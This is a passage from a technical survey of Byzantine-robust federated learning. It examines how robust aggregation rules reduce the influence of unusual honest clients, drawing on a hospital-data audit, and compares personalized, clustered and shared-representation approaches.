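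This loss of influence persists through training. For any rule designed for f̂ attackers, there is a problem on which the squared honest gradient stays at or above f̂/(n − f − f̂) · G², unless the model stays at its starting point. The proof again uses two groups of clients with different optima. The trained model is the same as if the smaller group, made up of f̂ honest clients, had never taken part.

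The paper also tested the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients, where the attackers sent random noise. Accuracy in percent was as follows:

| Attackers assumed | None present, very different clients (α = 0.1) | None present, similar clients (α = 10) | Four present, very different clients | Four present, similar clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.61 | 80.24 | 10.01 | 10.01 |
| 3 | 51.87 | 78.28 | 11.46 | 25.70 |
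| 4 | 48.47 | 77.93 | 54.58 | 75.80 |
| 7 | 43.38 | 77.87 | 43.69 | 74.02 |

With four attackers and very different clients, underestimating the number of attackers by one lowered the test score by 43 points, while overestimating it by three lowered the score by 11. A cautious server therefore has reason to overestimate. Doing so does little harm if clients are similar, but when they were very different and there were no attackers, it lowered the score by as much as 22 points. These figures are for the whole test set, so we can't tell from them which clients' data the models handled worse.

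*Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2025) criticizes existing defenses for needing an estimate of the number of attackers and proposes a method that doesn't need one. Removing this parameter doesn't remove the tradeoff, because the lower bound on a rule's coefficient depends on how many attackers the rule can tolerate, whether or not someone has to enter that number. For example, the median has no such parameter, but with ten honest clients its coefficient is 4/6, the same as the lower bound for a rule that assumes four attackers.

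### An audit of hospital data

To find out which clients lose influence, one needs data from real institutions. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, used three datasets from FLamby, a benchmark that keeps medical records divided by where they came from:

- **Heart disease:** four hospitals, from Cleveland with 199 training patients to Switzerland with 30. The model is a logistic regression.
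- **Breast cancer:** six regions with 248 to 40 training patients. A linear model predicts survival, and the score is the C-index, the share of comparable patient pairs that the model ranks correctly.
- **Skin lesions:** six centers with 9,930 to 351 training images. A linear classifier uses features from a fixed neural network, and the score is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class.

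The audit is a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed. It compares plain averaging, the two medians, the trimmed mean, Krum, MultiKrum, centered clipping and Bulyan, which selects candidates with Krum and then applies a trimmed mean. Malkani also tried versions that weight hospitals by their number of records. Every hospital and every pair of hospitals took a turn as the attacker, which required 54,214 training runs in total.

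Such small groups rule out some defenses. With one attacker, the original Krum needs at least five clients and Bulyan at least seven, so Bulyan was never usable and Krum was unusable on the heart data. With four hospitals, a trimmed mean that drops one value from each end is the same as the median. Bucketing is also rarely possible, because pairing six hospitals leaves only three buckets.

The next table shows scores when every hospital was honest but the server still defended against one attacker. All hospitals had equal weight. A number below 1 after a hospital's name means it had less influence than under plain averaging, so 0.5 means half as much.

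| Rule | Heart disease | Breast cancer | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 70.9 | 82.0 | 49.6 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 72.8 (Switzerland 0.49) | 79.2 (South 0.64) | 44.3 (center 0, 0.48) |
| Trimmed mean | 72.8 (Switzerland 0.49) | 80.5 (South 0.80) | 46.5 (center 0, 0.63) |
| Geometric median | 70.1 (Switzerland 0.66) | 79.7 (West 0.40) | 44.2 (center 0, 0.43) |
| Krum | not usable | 69.0 (South 0) | 23.2 (center 0, 0) |
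| MultiKrum | not usable | 81.2 (West 0.58) | 48.0 (center 3, 0) |
| Centered clipping | 73.4 (Switzerland 0.64) | 81.9 (West 0.87) | 49.4 (center 0, 0.83) |

The hospital in parentheses lost the most influence. On the skin-lesion data, the median reduced performance by 5.3 points, Krum by 26.4, and centered clipping by only 0.2. On the heart data, the median and centered clipping did better than the plain average.

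### Distant hospitals, large and small

Switzerland is the smallest hospital in the heart data, but center 0 is the largest in the skin-lesion data. Malkani explains the difference in influence by how far a hospital's update is from the consensus. Under both medians, the trimmed mean, and centered clipping, hospitals farther from the consensus tended to have less influence, with rank correlations from −0.49 to −1 across the datasets. The correlation between size and influence was positive on the heart data and negative on the other two datasets, where it reached −0.77.

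Robust rules are designed to discount distant updates, and the hospitals that send them are not always the small ones. The distance depends on a hospital's data and on the length of its updates, so nobody can predict from patient numbers alone which hospital will lose influence. The correlations with size are weak evidence of a general pattern because each covers only four or six hospitals. With six, even a correlation of −0.77 is not statistically significant.

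Small hospitals can also gain influence. On the skin-lesion data, the two medians gave the smallest center 1.56 to 1.67 times an equal share. Accuracy on that center's own images rose from 76.6% with plain averaging to 91.3% with the geometric median. On the breast cancer data, about 73% of the updates Krum selected came from Canada, which had the least data of any region, with 40 patients. That is 4.4 times an equal share, and it helps explain why Krum scored 13 points below plain averaging.

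A client that loses influence does not necessarily lose accuracy. The median halved Switzerland's influence, but the lowest accuracy at any heart hospital was 69.8%, compared with 66.6% under plain averaging. A hospital can benefit from a model it barely shaped if other hospitals' patients resemble its own. On the skin-lesion data, however, the median lowered the worst center's score from 43.8% to 37.1%.

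### Weighting hospitals by their number of records

Servers often give more weight to clients with more data. With plain averaging, this helped on all three datasets, raising the skin-lesion score from 49.6% to 54.8%. However, combining such weights with a median can give one hospital complete control.

To find a weighted median, the server sorts the values, adds up their weights from the smallest value upward, and returns the value at which the total reaches 50%. Center 0 holds 53.4% of the skin-lesion images, and the other five centers together hold 46.6%. The total can't reach 50% without center 0, so the server returns center 0's value in every coordinate. The geometric median has the same problem because it equals any point that has more than half of the weight.

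With all centers honest, the other five had between 0 and 0.01 times their proper influence. Center 1's accuracy fell from 74.3% under the weighted average to 43.1% under the weighted medians. These five centers would also have lost almost nothing by leaving, since removing any one of them made the trained model at most 0.7 points worse on that center's images.

A hospital can lose all influence even if no hospital holds a majority of the data. In the heart data, Cleveland holds 40.9%, Hungary 35.4%, a Veterans Affairs (VA) hospital 17.5% and Switzerland 6.2%. Switzerland supplies the weighted median only if the hospitals with smaller values hold between 43.8% and 50% of the data. This never happens, because the closest totals the other three can form are 40.9% (Cleveland alone) and 52.9% (Hungary and the VA hospital). Malkani measured Switzerland's influence as exactly zero. The worst-served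 hospital scored 58.8% with the weighted median and 63.0% with the weighted average.

If center 0 is the attacker, the weighted medians return its update unchanged. Centered clipping also fails when the server weights the clipped differences, because 53.4% of the weight pulls in one direction and at most 46.6% in the other. It is safer to select or trim updates without regard to size and apply the weights afterward. This worked for the trimmed mean and MultiKrum, although the weighted trimmed mean scored only 48.8% without an attack.

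### Separating lost data from attack damage

When a large hospital turns malicious, the server loses that hospital's honest data and also receives harmful updates. Malkani separated the two effects with a third training run:

1. In the clean run, every hospital is honest.
2. In the control run, the hospital is absent, and the remaining hospitals process exactly the same batches of records as before.
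3. In the attacked run, the hospital sends malicious updates.

The difference between the first two scores is the cost of the lost data, and the difference between the last two is the attack damage. All runs are scored on the same honest hospitals. The table gives both changes in points when the largest hospital attacks:

| Rule | Heart, Cleveland: lost data, attack | Breast cancer, Northeast: lost data, attack | Skin lesions, center 0: lost data, attack |
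|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −8.2, −7.2 | −3.8, −18.8 | −10.6, −8.5 |
| Coordinate-wise median | −19.1, +0.3 | −4.4, −3.6 | −7.5, −3.8 |
| Centered clipping | −19.0, −1.2 | −3.7, −8.7 | −10.4, −2.9 |
| Median weighted by records | −4.5, −4.3 | −4.7, −7.9 | −11.4, −25.1 |

With the unweighted median, the skin-lesion score fell by 11.3 points, and it would have fallen by 7.5 if center 0 had simply left. With the weighted median, it fell by 36.5 points, mostly because of the attack, and ended near random guessing. On the breast cancer data, Northeast holds only 28.6% of the records, and the attack often caused most of the loss.

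Cleveland's absence causes a loss of 8.2 points with the plain average and 19.1 with the median, although the same records are missing in both cases. "Lost data" therefore doesn't fully describe the first effect. Some of the median's loss must come from how it treats the three remaining hospitals, since it uses only one of their values in each coordinate.

Rejecting one hospital's update can make the server include another's that it would otherwise discard. In clean runs on the skin-lesion data, MultiKrum always discarded center 3's update. When center 0 attacked, MultiKrum rejected center 0's update instead and had to include center 3's. The score was 2.0 points higher than in the control run.

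The table leaves out ALIE because Malkani's version starts from the average of all honest updates, including the one the attacker would have sent if it were honest, so the attack partly restores the missing data. ALIE did show another way a defense can harm particular hospitals. On the heart data, a version that shifts the mean by one standard deviation was the mildest attack on average. It barely affected the worst-served honest hospital under plain averaging, but that hospital lost 9.5 points under the coordinate-wise median.

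These results come from few patients. Switzerland's test set has 16, so one patient changes its accuracy by 6 points. The breast cancer test sets include 32 deaths in total, with one in Canada and two in Europe. Malkani's confidence intervals cover differences between training runs, not the uncertainty from such small test sets.

The models are also all linear, and defenses may behave differently on full neural networks. Malkani trained one on the skin-lesion images with plain averaging, and it reached 61.5% over two runs, well above the scores in the audit. The audit assumes that hospitals report their number of records truthfully. An attacker that exaggerated its number would get more weight. In the audit's favor, the code is public and Malkani first reproduced FLamby's published results. He also fixed the rules for choosing settings in advance, though he had to amend the rule for the learning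 rate twice.

### Minority groups and rare data

A client can hold unusual data because its users belong to a minority. *Fair detection of poisoning attacks in federated learning* warns that defenses may discriminate against groups whose data legitimately differ from the majority's, and aims for detection that allows such differences. Malkani cites a 2023 workshop paper by Touat and Bouchenak, *Towards Robust and Bias-Free Federated Learning*, which observed unfairness between demographic groups when applying robust rules to tabular data. *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair?* (2025) reports that three robust training methods can introduce unfairness.

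Honest clients can lose influence because their data are poor, just as they can when their data are unusual. *RAB2-DEF* (2024) argues that existing defenses concentrate on stopping attacks and neglect fairness toward clients with poor data. A clinic with an old scanner, for example, may send updates that are far from those of other clients. Its patients still count in the honest loss, but its updates may be less useful. A lower weight is therefore easier to justify for this clinic than for one with good data on a rare disease.

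Rare data are also useful to attackers. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) designed backdoors that make a model misclassify inputs that look easy but rarely occur in training or test data. In one example, the attackers label photos of one airline's planes as trucks. The model then misclassifies those planes, but its accuracy on ordinary photos gives little sign of a problem.

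Wang and colleagues warn that such backdoors may have serious consequences for fairness, partly because the attack can harm people whose data are rare. A defense can harm them too. A server that rejects clients because their updates reflect unusual planes may also reject an honest client with correctly labeled photos of the same airline's planes. The model then has fewer correct examples to counter the attack.

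Wang and colleagues prove that, in general, a model that is robust to backdoors must also be robust to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake. Making models robust to adversarial examples is itself a major unsolved problem, so a perfect defense is unlikely to be available soon.

### What validity conditions require

So far, robustness has meant that the output is close to the honest average. Researchers in distributed computing often use validity conditions instead, which specify where the output may lie given the honest vectors. These conditions might seem to protect unusual clients because they refer to all honest vectors, not only their average.

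The classic condition, convex validity, requires the output to be a weighted average of the honest vectors, with no negative weights. Cambus, Milentijević and colleagues (2026) note in *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* that this is possible with f attackers among n clients only if f < n/(d + 1), where d is the length of the vectors. A model with a million parameters would need more than a million clients to tolerate one attacker.

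They propose a condition based on the minimum enclosing ball, the smallest ball that contains every honest vector. If its center is C and its radius is r, the output y must satisfy

‖y − C‖ ≤ c · r.

When c = 1, the output must lie inside the ball, and the number of clients needed can still grow with d. With a larger c, an honest majority is enough. Cambus and colleagues describe a rule that computes the ball for every group of n − f clients, then picks the point that minimizes the largest distance outside any ball, relative to that ball's radius. They prove that c is below √2 for this rule and 2(n − f)/(n − 2f) for the geometric median, which is 2.67 with ten clients and two attackers.

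Cambus and colleagues prove that a valid output lies within (c + 1)r of the honest average, so the condition limits the damage from an attack, but it doesn't protect unusual honest clients. Suppose all ten clients in the opening example are honest. The smallest ball then runs from 0 to 5, with center 2.5 and radius 2.5, so an output of 0 is valid even for c = 1. A server could copy one honest client in every round and always satisfy the condition.

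The condition can force the server to ignore the two unusual clients. If the server must tolerate two attackers, the eight clients that sent 0 may be the only honest ones. Their ball has radius zero, so c times the radius is also zero, and the only valid output is 0.

A little variation among the eight clients doesn't change this much. If their values range from −0.1 to 0.1 and average 0, the output must be within 0.1c of 0. For c = √2 that limit is about 0.14, while the average of all ten clients is still 1. A smaller c gives a stronger guarantee against attackers, but it also means the two clients can move the output even less if they are honest.

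### When is exclusion worth its cost?

The case for excluding unusual clients is that attackers can harm them more than a defense does. The table uses the audit's results on the skin-lesion data. It gives the balanced accuracy of the worst-served honest center, averaged over the six choices of attacker. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the probability of attack above which the defense gives this center a higher expected score than plain averaging.

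| Rule, equal weights | No attack | One attacker | Attack probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 45.5 | 38.5 | – |
| Centered clipping | 45.3 | 45.1 | about 3% |
| Trimmed mean | 41.5 | 42.7 | about 49% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 39.0 | 39.2 | about 90% |
| Geometric median | 39.5 | 37.8 | never worth it |

With the coordinate-wise median, the worst-served center loses 6.5 points when there is no attack and gains only 0.7 when there is one. With centered clipping, it loses almost nothing without an attack and gains 6.6 points under one. These results imply how likely an attack must be to justify each defense, but only for the attacks that Malkani tried. Against a strong enough attack, even the medians would be worth using when an attack is unlikely.

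The defenses helped least on the heart data. Averaged over attacks and attackers, accuracy fell to 64.3% with the plain average and to between 64.1% and 65.0% with the unweighted robust rules. The defenses therefore provided almost no benefit, but they still reduced Switzerland's influence.

A server that wrongly excludes a hospital could leave that hospital's patients with a much worse model, even if the average score hardly changes. Malkani tested models trained without a hospital on that hospital's own patients. In the worst cases, leaving the hospital out lowered accuracy by 34.4 points at a heart hospital (Hungary) and by 42.0 points at a skin-lesion center.

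*Attacks on fairness in Federated Learning* (2023) shows that an attacker who controls a small portion of the clients can make a model's accuracy unequal across groups. A server that accepts every unusual update to be inclusive could therefore end up with a less fair model. *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair?* describes the same dilemma, in which both the attack and the defense can make a model unfair.

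But excluding distant updates may not stop these attacks. *Fairis* (2026) argues that an attacker who keeps overall accuracy close to normal also sends updates that look normal, so rules like Krum and the median miss them. This argument is incomplete, because two equally accurate models can have very different parameters. Heterogeneity does make a malicious update easier to hide, though. *Fairis* proposes weighting clients by a fairness score instead of distance. *Attacks on fairness in Federated Learning* suggests that existing backdoor defenses may work, but leaves testing them to future work.

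Limiting a client's influence is often better than removing it. Suppose the server in the opening example repeats centered clipping with radius 2.5 until the result stops changing. The result is 0.625, where the downward pull of the eight clients at 0 (8 · 0.625 = 5) balances the clipped upward pull of the other two (2 · 2.5 = 5). Two honest clients at 5 would keep 62.5% of the influence they have in a plain average, and two attackers could not shift the result further by sending 5,000 instead of 5.

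## Do personalized and clustered models avoid the conflict?

The unavoidable error arises when all honest clients share a single model. The argument for it no longer applies if each client only needs a model for its own data. In the earlier ten-client example, the server can't tell whether the honest optimum is 1 or 0, but this ambiguity doesn't affect client 1, because its own best model is 4 whoever else is honest.

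Real clients have a limited number of records, so they can only estimate their own optimum, and they collaborate to reduce the sampling error. A client can always train alone instead, so attackers can at worst take away what it would have gained from collaborating, as long as it notices when collaboration has become harmful.

### Ditto

Li, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Ditto*, give each client a personal model in addition to the shared one. The server trains the shared model w as usual, and client i looks for the personal model v that minimizes

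Lᵢ(v) + (λ/2) · ‖v − w‖².

The second term penalizes the personal model's distance from the shared model. With λ = 0, the client trains alone. As λ grows without limit, its personal model approaches the shared one.

Suppose a client's loss is ½(v − 1)², so its personal model is (1 + λw)/(1 + λ). If w = 6 and λ = 1, the result is 3.5. If an attacker pushes w to 600, the result is 300.5 for λ = 1 and 55.5 for λ = 0.1. An attacker can therefore do unlimited damage at any fixed positive λ when the server uses a plain average. Either λ must shrink as attacks get stronger, or the server must replace the average with a robust rule.

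Li and colleagues calculate the best λ for a simple problem in which each client estimates a mean. The clients' true means vary with variance s², and the attackers' with a larger variance a². If V is the sampling variance of a client's own average and K_a of the K clients are attackers, the best value is

λ = V · K / (K · s² + K_a · (a² − s²)/(K − 1)).

For 20 clients with V = s² = 1, this gives λ = 1 without attackers and 0.49 with four attackers whose variance is 100. More local data also lowers the best λ, because V shrinks. The formula assumes that attackers draw random values, so it guarantees nothing against attackers who choose their values to do the most harm.

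Experiments on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, show the benefit and its limit. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on honest clients' own test data. In a model replacement attack, malicious clients scale up their updates to dominate the average.

| Attack | Shared model | Training alone | Ditto |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4 | 62.8 | 83.4 |
| 20% of clients with poisoned labels | 77.3 | 62.0 | 80.2 |
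| 80% of clients with poisoned labels | 57.4 | 60.7 | 67.2 |
| 10% model replacement | 51.7 | 62.2 | 68.5 |
| 20% model replacement | 31.4 | 62.0 | 61.3 |

Ditto still helped when 80% of clients had poisoned labels, a share at which no single-model method has a guarantee. But under the strongest attack it did slightly worse than having each client train alone. One reason may be that clients couldn't choose λ = 0. Those with enough validation data picked from 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 under strong attacks, and from 0.1, 1 and 2 otherwise. Li and colleagues assumed that clients know whether an attack is strong, which real clients would have to find out.

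Ditto can train its shared model w with any method, including a robust one. When 20% of clients carried out a model replacement attack, a shared model trained with gradient clipping reached 6.1% accuracy, while Ditto with clipping reached 67.2%. The same comparison lists Ditto without clipping at 65.0%, but the paper's main results give 61.3%, so small differences between these figures mean little. When 80% of clients had poisoned labels, adding clipping lowered Ditto's accuracy from 66.9% to 64.5%.

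Li and colleagues consider a model fairer when its accuracy varies less across honest clients. Without an attack, the standard deviation of accuracy on FEMNIST was 11 points for the shared model, 15 for training alone and 9 for Ditto. They also tested TERM, which promotes fairness by giving more weight to clients with high losses. Attackers can have high losses too, and with 20% poisoned labels TERM reached 63.6% accuracy, compared with 77.3% for the ordinary shared model. Ditto doesn't need to give suspicious clients more weight, because each client corrects the shared model with its own data.

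### How much should a client collaborate?

*Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients* (Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues, 2024) studies a similar compromise when the server uses a robust rule. Client i minimizes (1 − λ)Lᵢ + λL, where L is again the honest loss. The collaboration level λ ranges from 0, where the client trains alone, to 1, where the objective is fully shared.

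For mean estimation, the client combines its own average with the server's robust estimate, giving them weights of 1 − λ and λ. The collaboration level with the smallest error bound is approximately

λ* = V / ((1 + κ)V + uᵢ² + κu²).

V is the variance of the client's own average, uᵢ is the distance of its true mean from the honest average, and u² is the mean of uᵢ² over honest clients. Clients should therefore collaborate more if they have little data, and less if their true mean is far from the honest average or if there are many attackers.

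One of the simulations has 600 clients, of which 100 are attackers. Each client has 20 records with standard deviation 15, and the clients' true means have standard deviation 2. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The variance of a client's own average is V = 225/20 = 11.25.
2. For a typical client, uᵢ² and u² are both about 4.
3. Allouah and colleagues use the smallest possible robustness coefficient, κ = 100/(600 − 200) = 0.25.
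4. The best level is λ* = 11.25/(14.06 + 4 + 1) = 0.59.

λ* would be 0.74 with no attackers and 0.21 with 250. If all clients had the same true mean, λ* would be 0.8, so attackers make full collaboration suboptimal even without heterogeneity. For a client whose mean lies 6 away from the honest average, λ* would be only 0.22.

Divided by its value for training alone, the same bound is λ²/λ* − 2λ + 1. In the example, this ratio is 0.41 at the best level and 0.69 at full collaboration. When λ* is below one half, full collaboration has a worse bound than training alone. This is the case with 150 attackers, where λ* is 0.49.

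In the simulation with 150 attackers, Allouah and colleagues found that the right collaboration level halved the error compared with training alone, close to the 49% reduction that the bound predicts. The attackers flipped signs, though, and a stronger attack might favor a lower level. The formula also depends on quantities that a client doesn't know, such as the distance of its true mean from the honest average. In the experiments, finding the best level required comparing results at many levels.

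For classification, the part of the error bound due to attackers is proportional to λ²κG², so halving the collaboration level cuts this part to a quarter. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the best level is

(√(P/m) − Φ) / ((f/n)G²), limited to the range from 0 to 1,

where P measures the complexity of the models under consideration, m is the number of records per client, and Φ measures how much the client's data distribution differs from the honest average. If Φ is larger than √(P/m), the client should train alone even if no one is malicious. Four times as many records halve this threshold.

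Experiments with 20 clients on MNIST and a dataset of phishing websites fit this pattern. When clients had little MNIST data and three or six of the 20 were attackers, an intermediate level of collaboration gave the best accuracy. With nine attackers, the accuracy of full collaboration fell below 50%. The algorithm uses a lot of computation and communication because every client runs its own training procedure and requests gradients at its own model from all the others. With 600 clients, that is about 360,000 gradients per round.

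### Three ways to form clusters

Clients can also share a model only with others who need the same one. If a server could sort clients into such groups, it could train one model per group, and honest members of a group would no longer disagree about the best model. Methods for finding these groups differ in what they compare, and therefore in how far apart the groups must be.

Ghosh, Hong and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Federated Learning in a Heterogeneous Environment*, compare models that clients have trained alone:

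1. Each client trains a model on its own data and sends it to the server.
2. The server divides the models into K clusters. It repeatedly assigns each model to the nearest cluster center, computes the geometric median of each cluster, and moves the center to the average of the models near that median.
3. Each cluster trains its own model with a robust rule such as the trimmed mean.

The guarantee requires the true cluster centers to be at least of order σ√K apart, where σ here measures the noise in the clients' own models. The server must also start with reasonably good guesses of the centers. If clients have a lot of data, a simpler rule that connects any two models that are close enough works.

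In a test on search-ranking data from Yahoo, with 30% attackers, this approach had an estimation error of 0.125, compared with 0.256 for ordinary clustering and averaging. But Ghosh and colleagues defined the true groups by connecting similar queries and then removed the small groups. These choices made the groups well separated and left out the clients that are hardest to protect.

*Clustered Federated Learning* (Sattler and Samek, 2021) instead uses the geometry of the loss to find groups of clients that can train together. The method trains a single model, splits the clients into two groups according to their gradients at that model, and repeats the procedure within each group. For two clients with optima at 1 and 11, the single model is 6, and their gradients are 5 and −5. The server can find the right groups only if these gradients differ by clearly more than the sampling noise.

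*Provably Personalized and Robust Federated Learning* (Werner, He and colleagues, 2023) shows how noise can permanently put a client in the wrong group. In a version of its example, client 1 has gradient θ and client 2 has θ − ½. Client 3 belongs with client 2, but its noisy gradient is θ or θ − 1 with equal probability. At the single best model, θ = 1/3, client 3 sends the same gradient as client 1 half the time and is then grouped with it. Later splits only divide existing groups, so clients 2 and 3 never reunite.

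Werner and colleagues avoid this by forming the groups again in every round. Each client sends its personal model to all others, and they return their gradients at that model. The client then estimates its group's average gradient, starting with its own gradient as the estimate. It replaces every gradient farther than τ from the estimate with the estimate itself, averages the result to get a new estimate, and repeats. The clients must compute their gradients at the same model because each client's gradient is zero at its own optimum, so clients from different groups would look alike if each used its own optimum.

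In this method, different groups' gradients must differ by at least order σ/δᵢ, where σ² is the sampling noise and δᵢ is the group's share of all clients. A group with a tenth of the clients needs a separation of order 10σ, and one with a twentieth needs order 20σ. The share of attackers, βᵢ, must also be at most a small multiple of δᵢ, so the limit on attackers is stricter for smaller groups.

For a group of nᵢ clients whose data come from one source, separated from the others by Δ, the squared error of the estimated average is at most of order

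σ²/nᵢ + σ³/Δ + βᵢσΔ.

With σ = 1, Δ = 10, 75 clients in the group and 5% attackers, these terms are 0.013, 0.1 and 0.5. The attackers' term is the largest because attackers can place their gradients just inside the radius. The proof uses a larger radius when groups are farther apart, so this term grows with Δ.

The resulting bound on the squared gradient of each client's own loss goes to zero with more rounds, even with attackers. Werner and colleagues obtain this by assuming that whenever a group's average gradient is zero, every member's gradient is also zero. This is the condition G = 0 applied within each group, and clustering removes the error floor only if the groups meet it.

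They tested the method on MNIST with four groups of 75 clients. In one task, each group saw the images at a different rotation, and in the other, each group used differently shifted labels. Accuracy in percent was as follows:

| Method | Rotated images | Shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 46.6 | 22.2 |
| Ditto | 62.0 | 61.7 |
| Training alone | 71.3 | 75.2 |
| Clustering by Werner and colleagues | 75.4 | 77.0 |
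| Training within the true groups | 84.7 | 85.1 |

The clustering method gained 4.1 and 1.8 points over training alone, but it would have gained 13.4 and 9.9 if it had known the true groups. Ditto scored 9 to 14 points below training alone, so giving a client a personal model does not ensure that the client falls back on its own data when it should.

### Attackers who join the smallest group

Suppose 12 honest clients need the model 0, four honest clients need the model 10, and four more clients are attackers, making up 20% of the total. If the attackers all join the large group, they make up 4/16 = 25% of it. If they all join the small group, they make up 4/8 = 50% of it, and no algorithm can guarantee a useful answer for that group from the reports alone.

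For example, if the attackers all report 12, the server can't tell whether the group needs 10 or 12.

Ghosh and colleagues' theorem excludes this case, because it requires attackers to make up less than half of every cluster even if they all join the same one. With the groups of 12 and four honest clients above, the theorem allows at most three attackers, and adding honest clients to the larger group would not raise this limit. Clustering therefore protects a group only if its honest members outnumber all the attackers in the system. A single-model server also has the most trouble distinguishing the kind of group that is too small for this from attackers.

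The four honest clients can still train alone. If each client's own estimate has variance 11.25, as in the earlier example, averaging the four would reduce it to 2.8. The attackers can prevent this reduction, but they cannot push the variance above 11.25 if the clients recognize the problem and train alone.

Attackers can also disrupt the clustering by reporting values far from those of the honest clients. If they report 1,000 and the server uses ordinary clustering to find exactly two groups, the server puts the attackers in one group and all 16 honest clients in the other. Ghosh and colleagues designed their procedure to resist such outliers, but it depends on a good starting guess.

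*Byzantine-Robust Clustered Federated Learning* (2023) describes an earlier method that tries to place Byzantine clients in a cluster of their own. This can work against attackers who behave differently from everyone else, but not against those who imitate an honest group. Vo, Ma and colleagues report in *Practical Poisoning Attacks with Limited Byzantine Clients in Clustered Federated Learning* (2025) that existing Byzantine defenses are inadequate for clustered methods.

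### Returning several answers

When a server can't certify one answer, it can return a short list that contains a good one. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant studied this approach, called list-decodable learning, in *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2017). It can work even if most of the data are malicious.

In the example, the server could return 0, 10 and 12, since at least four clients support each of these models. The list stays short because 20 clients can form at most five separate groups of four. Each honest client then tests the models on its own records and keeps the best one. The attackers' model does no harm if every client can tell that another fits better.

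A client needs enough data to make this choice. If its own average has a variance of 11.25, and so a standard deviation of about 3.4, a client whose true mean is 10 will often get an average closer to 12 than to 10. To choose correctly between the two about 98% of the time, it would need a standard deviation of about 0.5, and an average that precise would already be a good estimate without the list. The list is more useful when the models are far apart, or when choosing between a few models takes much less data than training one.

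### A shared representation with local heads

Clients may need different models that still have a large part in common. A neural network can be divided into a representation, which turns raw inputs into useful features, and a head, which turns those features into a prediction. Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*, train the representation together and keep a linear head on each client. One round works as follows:

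1. The server sends the current representation to all clients.
2. Each honest client fits its own head to one batch of data.
3. It computes the gradient of the representation on a separate batch and sends it with momentum.
4. The server combines these vectors with a robust rule and updates the representation.

Suppose one client's targets are x₁ + 0.5x₂ and another's are 3(x₁ + 0.5x₂). No single linear model fits both. But if the clients share the feature x₁ + bx₂ but have separate heads of 1 and 3, then b = 0.5 is best for both. Both have zero gradient there, so they have no permanent disagreement about b for attackers to exploit.

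Toso and colleagues prove that the squared gradient of the representation, averaged over T rounds, is at most of order

initial error/√T + κ · (data error) + gradient noise/√T.

The data error shrinks as clients use more samples per round, and the bound has no permanent term for differences between clients. The theorem assumes that one representation and a suitable linear head can fit each honest client's data up to random label noise. It also assumes that training starts close to the right representation, that every round uses fresh data, and that κ is sufficiently small. It is not known whether the limit on κ is necessary.

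A related bound on prediction error includes the data error even when there are no attackers. Part of the data error is proportional to the number of representation parameters divided by the number of samples per client, and adding clients does not reduce this part. For a representation with a million parameters, the bound therefore guarantees little accuracy for clients with a few hundred records, although their accuracy may be much better in practice.

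The experiments compare this approach with robust training of a single model. In the classification experiments, each round had 50 honest and five Byzantine clients, and the server used NNM with Krum or the trimmed mean. With Krum under the mimic attack, accuracy on the clients' own test data rose from 46.4% with the single model to 88.5% on CIFAR-10, and from 70.3% to 92.4% on FEMNIST.

Part of the gain on CIFAR-10 probably comes from an easier task. Each client had images from only two classes, so its local head had to distinguish just those two, while the shared model had to choose among ten. Toso and colleagues also don't report how well clients do when they train alone, so it is unclear how much collaboration helped.

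In a third test, on exam scores from 139 schools, the mean squared error under ALIE with Krum fell from 0.76 to 0.63. Predicting each school's average score gave an error of 0.88, so the models learned more than the differences in average scores between schools.

### What do clients give up?

Personal models don't help if the goal is one common model. A medical association may want a single diagnostic tool with the same rules everywhere, and a new hospital may need a model before it has labeled records of its own. Ditto's shared model could meet both needs, but it has the same error floor as any other shared model. If the hospitals shared only a representation, the new hospital would still need labeled data to fit its own head.

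Clients with little data lose the most when attackers force them to collaborate less. The next table applies the formula from the mean estimation example to clients with different numbers of records. The errors are upper bounds that omit the proof's constant factor of 3, and each client uses its best collaboration level.

| Records per client | Error when training alone | Error bound, no attackers | Error bound, 100 attackers among 600 |
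|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 112.5 | 3.9 | 25.6 |
| 20 | 11.25 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| 200 | 1.125 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

Attackers raise the bound by only 6% for clients with 200 records, but make it more than six times as large for clients with two. Clients with two records still do much better by collaborating than by training alone if they choose the right level of collaboration, but they have almost no data with which to choose it. In the Ditto experiments, clients with fewer than four validation samples had to use a fixed λ.

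## What do simulated data splits show about robustness?

Most experiments on Byzantine robustness divide a public dataset, such as MNIST or CIFAR-10, among simulated clients. The researchers choose how the clients' data differ, and this choice can change which defense performs best.

### Three ways to divide a dataset

One method is to sort the examples by label and give each client a consecutive block, as Karimireddy and colleagues did in the MNIST tests described earlier. With 20 clients and ten equally common digits, each client gets half the images of one digit.

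In one version of the Dirichlet split, each client draws its own label proportions. Suppose three clients hold 100 pictures each, all of cats or dogs. The draws might look like this:

| | α = 0.1 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | 99 cats, 1 dog | 46 cats, 54 dogs |
| Client 2 | 0 cats, 100 dogs | 61 cats, 39 dogs |
| Client 3 | 93 cats, 7 dogs | 52 cats, 48 dogs |

At α = 0.1, there is an 81% chance that at least 90% of a client's pictures show the same animal. At α = 10, there is a 93% chance that neither animal makes up more than 70%.

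*Blades* (Li, Ngai and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark suite for attacks and defenses, uses another version. For each class, it randomly draws the share of images that each client receives. If three clients get 97%, 3% and 0% of 1,000 cat images and 1%, 11% and 88% of 1,000 dog images, they end up with 980, 140 and 880 images. Clients therefore differ in how many images they hold as well as in their mix of labels. With 100 clients and ten equally common classes, the standard deviation of the number of images per client is about 95% of the average at α = 0.1 and 10% at α = 10.

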